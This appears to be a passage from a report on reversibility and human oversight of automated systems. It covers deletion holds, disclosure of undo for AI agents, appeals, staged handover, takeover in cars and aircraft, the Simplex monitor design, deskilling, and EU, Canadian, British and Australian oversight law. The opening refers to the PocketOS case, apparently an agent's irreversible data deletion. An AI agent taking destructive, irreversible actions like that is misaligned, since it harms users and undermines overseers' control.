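Railway had reason to know about the gap in its deletion delay. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told another customer that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website and that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to the API and to the backups themselves. Candea and colleagues had recommended several lines of defence because recovery can also fail, and PocketOS recovered its data only because the last one worked.

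### What a hold is worth

A hold is a delay between a decision and its full effect, such as Railway's 48 hours. Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how often actions are wrong, how bad the errors are, how many of them the hold catches, and what is lost by waiting.

Suppose an action gains 100 if it is right, which happens 90% of the time, and loses 2,000 if it is wrong. Acting at once has an expected value of

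0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 2,000 = −110

A hold costs 5 and lets someone catch 80% of the errors, so only 2% of actions still go wrong:

0.90 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 − 5 = +45

Never acting at all would be worth zero. The hold therefore turns an action that was not worth taking into one that is.

The hold's value comes entirely from what someone learns during the delay. If nobody checks anything, the hold just adds its cost and the result is −115. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, in a paper on whether to develop natural land. A developer who waits can still build next year, whereas building now destroys wilderness that cannot be restored if people later value it more. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information may arrive, a simple comparison of expected benefits makes irreversible development look too attractive, even to someone who does not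 mind risk, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide later.

Holds are not always worthwhile. With the same gains and losses, the hold prevents 80% of losses of 2,000 each, saving an average of 1,600 per wrong action. Since holding an action loses 5, the hold is worthwhile only if more than one action in 320 is wrong. A very accurate system would do better to act at once.

Waiting can also reduce the benefit of a correct action. If the delay cuts the gain from 100 to 50, the hold is worth

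0.90 × 50 − 0.02 × 2,000 − 5 = 0

which is no better than doing nothing. The DWP's extra check on a benefit advance typically takes a day, and the claimant may have no money for food that day. For a patient who needs emergency surgery, waiting can itself be the irreversible choice, so Arrow and Fisher's argument does not automatically favour delay.

Delaying actions has costs, which is a reason to hold some and not others. A bank could let a customer's usual rent payment go through immediately and hold a first payment of £20,000 to a stranger. Holds are especially suitable for data deletions, because storage is cheap and few people need their data to disappear the same day.

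### What the builders of AI agents disclose

Before an organization uses an AI agent, it should be able to find out which of the agent's actions it can undo. Shi and DiFranzo looked for this information in 63 public documents about agents and related systems. Of these, 46 were research papers, and most of the rest were technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They counted recovery as clearly present only if a document described a way to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an effect on the outside world. They did not count retrying a task, since sending a second email, for example, does not retract the first.

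Only two of the 63 documents met this standard. Another 38 described recovery partially, for example by mentioning snapshots without explaining which effects they could reverse. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 described how it recorded its actions. Only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action and have someone review it, and it discussed contestable AI in general rather than a working agent.

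The review does not show that only two systems can recover, because one person did most of the coding, the documents were not a representative sample, and many of the research papers had other aims. A company may also have undisclosed safeguards. But a customer choosing an agent can rely only on what its maker discloses, and a partial description can mislead. Railway, for example, described its 48-hour window in one part of its documentation and the permanent deletion in another.

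Shi and DiFranzo recommend describing an undo by its consequences. A programmer can reverse a change to a shared code repository with one command, but that does not recall a release that customers have already downloaded. If an agent cancels an airline booking, the airline may resell the seat, and rebooking the passenger could mean a different flight. Where no repair is possible, Shi and DiFranzo want the maker to say so and to require more evidence and a more independent check before the agent acts. Under this rule, an airline's agent could search for flights freely but would have to show the customer the exact itinerary, price and restrictions before buying a non-refundable ticket.

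### Reversal for the people affected

An operator can restore a database without asking anyone, but a person who has received a wrong decision usually has to persuade an organization to reverse it, and may first have to find out that a decision was made.

Suppose a council's software wrongly decides that a tenant was overpaid £900 in housing support. The tenant first needs a notice that reaches her and gives the decision a reference number. Shi and DiFranzo consider such an identifier essential because it lets a person point to one action without seeing the system's internal records. They would extend this to people who never used the system. If an AI agent cancels a booking for two travellers at the request of one, the other needs to know what happened and whom to contact.

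The reasons have to be specific enough for her to find the mistake. If the council writes "We counted £1,200 from your employer in June" rather than "Your income was too high", she can reply that she left that job in May. The council also has to keep the evidence for as long as she can appeal, though keeping everything forever would create a privacy problem. Shi and DiFranzo suggest different retention periods for different kinds of action, and keeping the relevant records longer once a dispute begins.

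An appeal needs a reviewer who can change the result. For an AI agent, Shi and DiFranzo want the organization to state who reviews a challenge, what evidence the organization keeps and what remedies are available. A complaint form that leads to a general feedback inbox would not meet that standard.

Whether the council collects the debt during the tenant's appeal can matter as much as the result. If it takes £90 a month and the appeal lasts four months, she will have paid £360 by the time the reviewer finds that she owed nothing. A refund may come too late to prevent rent arrears. If the council suspends collection instead and the debt turns out to be real, it gets the same £360 a few months later. Waiting for the money usually harms the council much less than it would harm her, which is a strong argument for suspending collection automatically when someone appeals.

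Suspending collection until an appeal is decided also gives people with weak cases a reason to file one. The council could decide obviously hopeless appeals quickly, which would be fairer than collecting from everyone who appeals.

Whether to suspend a decision during an appeal is a harder choice when the decision stops a payment. An insurer that suspends its decision to end a patient's nursing care has to keep paying during the appeal, and may never recover the money if the patient loses. But if it stops paying and the patient wins, she cannot go back and receive the care she missed. Because the insurer risks money while the patient risks her health, continuing to pay is usually the better choice if the appeal is quick. A slow appeal makes this much more expensive, so insurers would have a good reason to employ more reviewers.

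Winning the appeal corrects the council's own record, but copies may remain elsewhere. The council may have sent the £900 debt to a collection company, which may have reported it to a credit agency, and a landlord may then have turned the tenant down. Database researchers worked on a version of this problem decades ago. Gray describes a proposed ledger that would record which later transactions had relied on each value, so that a correction could pass automatically to all of them. Most people who looked at the idea were discouraged because they expected such a system to be slow, and one researcher showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

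A council can use a simpler method. It can keep a list of every organization that received the record, send each of them the correction, ask for confirmation and require them to pass the correction on. The council cannot reverse the landlord's refusal, which is a separate decision, but it can give the tenant a letter confirming that the debt was the council's mistake. She can use the letter to ask the landlord to reconsider, though someone else may be living in the flat by then.

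## Handing over control in stages

A council that finds a fault in its benefits software can correct past decisions and switch the software off, but someone still has to decide next month's claims. If the staff who used to decide them have left or forgotten how, the council may have to keep running software it no longer trusts. *Staged handover* reduces this risk by passing control between people and machines in steps, each with conditions for moving forward or back. The two directions need separate plans because people can usually hand work to a machine as slowly as they like, but may have to take it back within seconds when something goes wrong.

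### From people to the machine

The city that uses software to decide who gets a discounted bus pass could hand over the work in five stages:

| Stage | What the software does | Go on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Decides real applications, but nobody sees or uses the answers | An independent check finds few serious errors in any group | Errors cluster in one group |
| Advice | Shows officials a recommendation | Officials decide better with it and catch planted errors | Officials follow wrong advice |
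| Approval of each action | Prepares a decision and waits for an official | A check of approved cases finds errors below the limit | Officials approve planted errors |
| Supervised action | Issues decisions that officials can stop | Officials stop it in time during a drill | Alarms arrive faster than officials can answer |
| Independent action | Decides routine cases alone, and staff check a sample later | (last stage) | The sample contains a serious error, or the rules change |

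In the silent trial, officials decide every application as before. When the software disagrees with an official, either could be wrong, so a third person should judge the case without knowing which answer came from the software. That person should also check some cases where the two agree. A silent trial harms nobody, but it cannot show how officials will behave once they see the recommendations, so the advice stage tests that.

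A long run of approvals is poor evidence that software is ready to act alone, because officials may approve cases out of habit. The city needs to recheck a sample of the approved decisions to estimate how many were right.

The city can stop before the last stage, or apply it to only some decisions. For example, it could let the software grant passes on its own but require an official to approve refusals, because a pass granted by mistake costs the city a little money, while a wrongful refusal may leave someone unable to get to work.

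Going back a stage prevents new errors, but past decisions still need a rollback or a compensating action. If the city dismisses its officials once the software works alone, it can no longer return to the stages that depend on them.

### Starting with a small share

The city can also limit how many people a new version affects by giving it a small share of cases at first and increasing that share only if the results are good. Software engineers call this a *canary release*.

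Suppose the city gets 10,000 applications a month and gives the software 1% of them. A fault that spoils 5% of decisions then harms about 5 people in the first month instead of 500. The chance that all 100 decisions come out right despite the fault is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

so there will almost certainly be something to find, provided that somebody checks. The city should pick the 100 at random, since a trial on the simplest applications reveals little about the difficult ones.

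Each step also has to last long enough for errors to surface. If refused applicants typically take two months to complain, a city that goes from 1% to 100% in three weeks will finish before most of them do. The city should set its conditions for expanding in advance, because an organization under pressure to save money can explain away a bad result, as when DHS expanded Robodebt although most people in its pilots had never replied. Some faults appear only at full scale. A handful of robotaxis would not have produced the queue of requests that built up during the San Francisco blackout.

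An authority can limit the conditions in which a system may act instead of the number of cases it handles. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows cars to keep their lane and speed without the driver's input only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version also capped the speed at 60 km/h, and the version in force from January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h.

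### How many cases are enough

Suppose the software makes a serious error in a share p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them contain no serious error is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the city can rule out any error rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n

A run of 300 cases without a serious error supports only the claim that the serious error rate is below about 1%. To support a rate below 0.1%, the city needs about 3,000 such cases. If one serious error turns up, the city needs about 474 cases instead of 300 to support the 1% claim.

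Requiring a test with no errors also rejects many good systems. Software with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the stricter limit, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. The city could instead allow up to three errors in about 7,750 cases. This would give the same protection against bad software, and the good software would pass 46% of the time, but the city would have to check more than twice as many cases.

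The calculation assumes that someone notices every serious error. If checkers miss half of them, a clean run of 300 supports a serious error rate below 2% rather than below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred applications from one school, all on the same form, may succeed or fail together, and would then provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent cases.

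Error rates are even harder to establish for rare groups. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, a run of 3,000 decisions without an error includes only about 60 of them, which is enough to support an error rate below about 5% for that group. When disasters are rare, the number of cases needed can be impractical to collect. Road deaths in the United States occur at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so a carmaker would need nearly 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that its cars do no worse.

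Even a large sample of past cases becomes less reliable when conditions change. A new tax form can suddenly raise the error rate, and a software update can introduce new errors. The city then has to repeat at least part of the test, perhaps by returning to supervised action for the affected applicants.

New UN rules for automated driving require a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and require the manufacturer to support this claim with a structured argument, simulations, and tests on tracks and roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also keep monitoring performance after release (UN News, 2026).

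The rules are less definite about sample size. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarizes two proposals by the European Commission for the accompanying guidance. One encourages manufacturers to use calculations to explain how many people they chose for user tests. The other covers tests of what happens when the automation gives up control. It removes references to user numbers and statistical methods, and instead encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios. The right number of test drivers depends on the system, but a regulator needs to know whether a manufacturer tested 10 drivers or 300 to judge its report that all of them took over safely.

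### From the machine to people

Bainbridge explains that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator's picture of the process consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, and it takes time to build. Someone who must take over suddenly from an automatic system has to act on minimal information.

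A handover to a person therefore needs four things:

1. A warning, as early as possible.
2. The current state of the work, including what the machine was trying to do.
3. Confirmation that the person has taken control.
4. A fallback state, meaning a safe condition that the system can reach and hold without help, in case nobody responds.

For the council's benefits software, the current state would include which claims are half finished, which letters have gone out and which payments fall due that day. Without this list, an official could pay one claimant twice and miss another.

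Control engineers have a precise method for passing on the state, which they call *bumpless transfer*. Take a controller that keeps the water in a tank at a set level by adjusting the inlet valve:

valve opening = K × error + I

The error is how far the water is below its target. K determines how strongly the controller reacts to it, and I is a running total that builds up from past errors. Suppose an operator has been holding the valve at 60% by hand, the water is 0.2 metres too low, and K is 50 percentage points per metre. If I still has an old value of 20, then switching to automatic control sets the valve to

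50 × 0.2 + 20 = 30%

and the flow suddenly drops by half although the tank needs more water. To avoid this bump, the controller keeps adjusting I while the operator is in charge, so that its formula always gives the actual valve position. Here I becomes 50, the first automatic command is 60%, and the controller makes gradual corrections from there. When control passes the other way, the operator's dial follows the valve during automatic operation, so it already points to the right position when the operator takes hold of it.

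An engineer can't set a person's understanding instantly, as they can set I, but the machine can make the handover less abrupt. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 lets a car keep helping with the steering after the driver takes over and gradually reduce that help.

### Taking over a moving car

The same regulation sets out the whole handover. While the system drives, it must check that the driver could take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

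A request then runs as follows:

1. The car stops any film or other distraction on its own screens and carries on driving.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the request more insistent.
3. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response, the car checks for attention, for example from the direction of the driver's gaze, before it gives up control.
4. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre* after 10 seconds at the earliest. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

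At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, the car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking. It stops about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request began. For something the car knows about in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come at least 524 metres before the exit at this speed so that the car can stop before reaching it.

An obstacle 100 metres ahead leaves no time to hand over control in stages. In such an emergency, the regulation requires the car to brake hard without relying on the driver, and allows it to swerve if that is safe.

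Experiments support that choice. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Under the UN regulation's timing, the car would have stopped before the slowest driver took over. The range probably overstates the delay in a crisis, because nobody had a reason to hurry.

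A driver who responds quickly may still respond badly. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. A car's checks of a driver's hands and eyes can confirm that the driver is present and looking, but not that the driver has understood the traffic.

According to a United Nations (2026) notice, a more general UN regulation on automated driving will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the companion text by the software company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes systems that need a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request, from systems that do not. A system that needs a fallback user must verify that the person is ready before it transfers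 control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. China has a similar requirement in a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

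One of the two pilots in the cockpit announced that he had the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

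The handover failed in almost every respect. The crew got no warning that the autopilot was about to disconnect and no clear message that the airspeed readings had failed. The aircraft also responded more sharply to sideways movements of the controls than it had a moment earlier, which is the opposite of a bumpless transfer. The pilot confirmed that he had control, but he did not understand the state of the aircraft, and he could not stop it in flight.

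The aircraft had something close to a fallback state. If the pilots had kept the nose and the engine power roughly where they were, it would very probably have flown on until the readings recovered, which took about a minute. Other crews had come through similar failures safely. The BEA pointed out that these pilots had not trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude or for flying by hand there. It also criticized the displays and the stall warning. The warning stopped when the measured speed became extremely low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. The accident therefore supports more manual practice, but practice alone would have left the pilots with the same misleading signals.

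### A simple controller in reserve

Control can also pass to a second machine. In the *Simplex* design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha explained in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller runs the system as long as it stays within limits. Otherwise, a monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly verified. The switch has to happen while the system is still in its *recovery region*, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can bring it to safety.

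Suppose a learned controller steers a warehouse robot towards a wall at 2 metres a second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 1 m/s². The robot then needs

2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks every half second and the speed stays the same, the robot travels 1 metre between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch at the first check that finds the robot less than 3 metres from the wall. If it waited until 2 metres, the robot might already be at 1.5 metres by the next check, too close to stop.

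The advantage is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned controller, however complicated or unpredictable it is, because the monitor and the brake keep the robot off the wall. But this guarantee holds only under the conditions the engineers assumed. If spilled oil halves the braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall. The monitor would also fail if its distance sensor were faulty.

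Simplex also needs a safe action that is simple to specify, such as braking. If a new calculation would cut someone's payment by more than half, a benefits office could pay last month's amount and send the case to an official. No comparably simple rule can decide when an elderly patient is ready to leave a nursing facility, though continuing care until a doctor decides would at least be the safer error.

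### When to stop and when to carry on

Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast the fault develops and what a shutdown costs. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An operator can shut a plant down by hand if it can run safely for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If the fault develops somewhat faster, an operator may be able to gain time with a response practised until it needs no thought. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that they should not build the process.

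This answers one part of the objection to a human fallback, that it can be too slow. The other part is that the person may be worse at the task than the machine, even on cases the machine often gets wrong. Average accuracy is a poor guide to who should decide, because software may be much less accurate on the hard cases it hands over. Suppose software is right 99% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the applications it passes to officials. Officials who get 80% of those applications right improve the result, even though 80% is below the software's overall accuracy. If they got only 50% right, the city would do better to delay the decision or ask for more evidence than to hand it to them.

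Stopping can itself be dangerous, since a car at rest in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash that the stop was meant to prevent. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, such as on the hard shoulder, but if it cannot change lanes, it stops in its own. Stopping there is still better than driving on with nobody in control, but much worse than reaching the hard shoulder.

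Smith has argued for years that the definition of a "minimal risk condition", the safe state an automated car is supposed to reach, should have a minimum standard. Otherwise a company could count any stop as safe. He thinks a robotaxi that stops in a busy lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not stop, should arguably count as a vehicle that still needs a person ready to take over. He also wants companies and regulators to plan for emergencies in which communications fail or there are too few remote assistants, because a car that gets no response to its request for help has not reached a fallback state while it waits.

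The new UN rules use the phrase "mitigated risk condition", which sounds less demanding. To prevent a weaker reading for cars without a fallback user, the engineering body SAE has proposed guidance, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which would make clear that systems with and without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group's experts recommended leaving out an explanation of how the two kinds of vehicle would differ in reaching this condition, because the group had not fully explored the question. It also reports that the group has put remote assistance on its list of future work.

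Some systems have no safe way to stop. A hospital ventilator has to keep the patient breathing, and a benefits office that stops all payments leaves people without rent money. These systems must fall back to a reduced service instead. A ventilator can switch to a basic fixed rhythm, and the office can repeat last month's payments. That will overpay some people, but an overpayment is easier to correct than an eviction.

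### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge describes how experienced operators move a process to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become an inexperienced operator. When that person has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, and the job demands more skill than usual. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned by running them manually, which later generations of operators would not have done.

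During a colonoscopy, doctors look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without this help after they had begun to use it regularly.

The study covered four centres in Poland and 19 experienced doctors. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

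If AI caused the fall, it did so remarkably fast. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients or the season may have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

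| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The apparent gain in their later figure disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences such as patients' age and sex. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the loss could be nearly as large as in the Polish study. AI also did not measurably help these doctors, who may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian design is stronger because it followed the same doctors for longer, but it had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25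 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Loss of skill in colonoscopy is a reasonable concern, but these results do not establish that it happens.

Different parts of a skill may also fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' handling of the controls was rusty but largely intact, while they had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the navigation computer and recognizing a failed instrument. Practice limited to steering by hand would not address this larger problem.

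### Practice, drills and proof

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators already wanted to, and she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching it to manual.

When a machine does the job better, practising without it means worse results. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. If they did 100 colonoscopies without AI for practice, they might therefore miss polyps in about 8 patients. Practising on recorded examinations instead would maintain their ability to spot polyps but not their handling of the instrument. Neither colonoscopy study tested whether practice prevents a loss of skill, so neither can be used to estimate how much practice would be enough.

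Operators can practise on simulators without risk to real patients or plants. According to Bainbridge, a basic simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately takes a realistic one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should include problems that are known to the trainer but new to the trainees, to teach them general ways of finding faults. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to act intelligently. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little experience from ordinary work.

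A drill with the system switched off tests the organization as well as the individual. It can reveal that the paper forms are out of date, that only one employee knows the old procedure, or that the telephone list is stored in the system that is down. Managers should not announce every drill in advance, because staff who expect one will read the manual beforehand. In a dangerous plant, the drill should start on a simulator or on one unit, with the automatic safety shutdown still working.

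The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, recommends both regular work without AI and proof that overseers can override it. A supervisor can stop a robot without being able to do its work, and an auditor can find a wrong payment by comparing it with later tax records, so the article goes too far when it concludes that an overseer who could not do the job unaided offers only a signature. It also notes that leading models now far outscore human experts on a test of doctoral-level science questions. Where a machine can do what no person could, practice will not produce a manual fallback, and the organization needs an independent check or a safe way to stop.

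Where the plan does depend on people, the organization should prove that it works before the system goes live and repeat the test afterwards. Suppose the city plans to return to manual decisions if its bus-pass software fails. It has kept five officials who can each decide 20 applications a day. Over 21 working days they can handle

5 × 20 × 21 = 2,100 applications

out of the 10,000 that arrive each month. A backlog of 7,900 would build up in the first month, even if the officials had lost none of their skill. The city could train more staff, or it could automatically extend every existing pass for two months and have the officials decide new applications from people who need a pass to get to work. It should run this plan for a day or two to check that the officials really manage 20 applications each and get them right.

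## What laws require of human oversight

A city that tests whether five officials can take over from its software does more than most laws require. Laws on automated decisions usually require a person to be available, and some specify what that person must be able to do, but they rarely require anyone to check that the person catches errors.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a ban on such decisions, so it protects people even if they have never objected.

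An organization may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The word "solely" makes the ban easy to evade. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that any nominal human involvement exempts a decision from the ban if it is read literally. European privacy regulators have tried to prevent this by advising that a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement.

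The Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender probably did not know those details, so neither company could or would explain the refusal.

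The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was poor. An agency whose score is used this way must therefore meet the conditions of Article 22 itself, even if an employee of the lender signs the refusal letter.

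The court did not set a percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores probably meets the test, but one that refuses 60 may not. A high rate of agreement with the software is also ambiguous, as are the high approval rates for coding agents. Some official guidance nevertheless treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green objects that this guidance encourages people to override the software more often, even though their overrides tend to make decisions worse.

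### Article 14, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes into much more detail about the overseer. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The Act's definition of AI generally excludes formulas written entirely by people, so the Act probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to any kind of software.

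Article 14 requires the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to do five things. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The table applies these duties to a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants.

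| The recruiter must be able to | The provider's part, for example | The deployer's part, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Warn that it ranks people with career breaks badly | Train her to look for such cases |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Design a screen that does not push her towards the top name | Give her enough time to read applications |
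| Interpret the output correctly | Explain that a score of 70 is not a 70% chance of success | Check that she has understood this |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Let her change the ranking | Give her the authority to do so without punishment |
| Intervene or stop the system | Build in a stop that leaves it in a safe state | Tell her when to use it |

These duties correspond fairly well to three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Being able to override or stop the system gives overseers causal power, and understanding the system and interpreting its output give them epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias helps with self-control. Article 14 does not mention the fourth condition, fitting intentions. Neither article sets a minimum time per case.

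The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a warning may change little, as with the recruiters in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. All five duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers considerable freedom.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt where lawmakers consider this disproportionate.

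### When the duties begin

In December 2026, none of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to take effect for hiring, benefits and the other listed uses on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. AI in machinery, such as factory robots, will get comparable requirements under a separate law.

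A system already on the market when the rules begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model, so if a company sells one copy of its ranking software before December 2027, it can sell identical copies afterwards under the same exemption. An employer could buy one in 2029 and have none of the oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

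The exemption spares companies the cost of redesigning products that work well, but it also gives them a reason to keep a bad design, since a major improvement would end the exemption.

The European Union also weakened a training duty that already applied. Organizations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Smaller companies had found the old duty burdensome. But an employer can now comply by offering recruiters a course without checking whether they can recognize a bad ranking.

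### Canada grades decisions by their impact

Canada's federal government adopted a directive on automated decisions in 2019. It covers rule-based systems as well as AI, and places each system in one of four levels by the likely impact of its decisions. The effects range from usually brief and reversible at the lowest level to irreversible and permanent at the highest.

Software alone may make decisions at the two lower levels. For the two higher levels, the 2021 version that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" during the process, and a person must make the final decision. A wrongly delayed permit for a park event might belong at the bottom, while removing someone from the country might belong near the top.

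Grading decisions this way is sensible when human attention is scarce, because it directs that attention to the errors that are hardest to repair. But a person who must make the final decision is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and can approve without thinking. Departments also assess their own systems, so a department that wants to automate has a reason to rate the impact as low.

Britain loosened its rules in 2025, when its Data (Use and Access) Act replaced the inherited version of Article 22. The Act allows most fully automated decisions if people can find out about them, respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also treats a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder to avoid the rules by having a person rubber-stamp the result.

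### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for them. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language online, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The second was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit such systems, including for fairness and bias.

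The government accepted both, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Since both asked it only to "consider" a reform, accepting them committed it to little. But elsewhere in the response it made a firmer promise, to develop "a comprehensive and consistent legal framework".

Parliament has enacted parts of this. In October 2024, a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old appeals tribunal. The law that created it also revived the Administrative Review Council, which examines how well government decisions are reviewed. The law addresses one of Robodebt's failures, in which the department kept raising averaged debts although tribunal members repeatedly rejected them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had also recommended that departments tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions.

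A change to Australia's Privacy Act, passed in late 2024, takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organizations the Act covers, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially contributes to, and what kinds of personal information it uses. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had also promised a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but the 2024 law did not include it.

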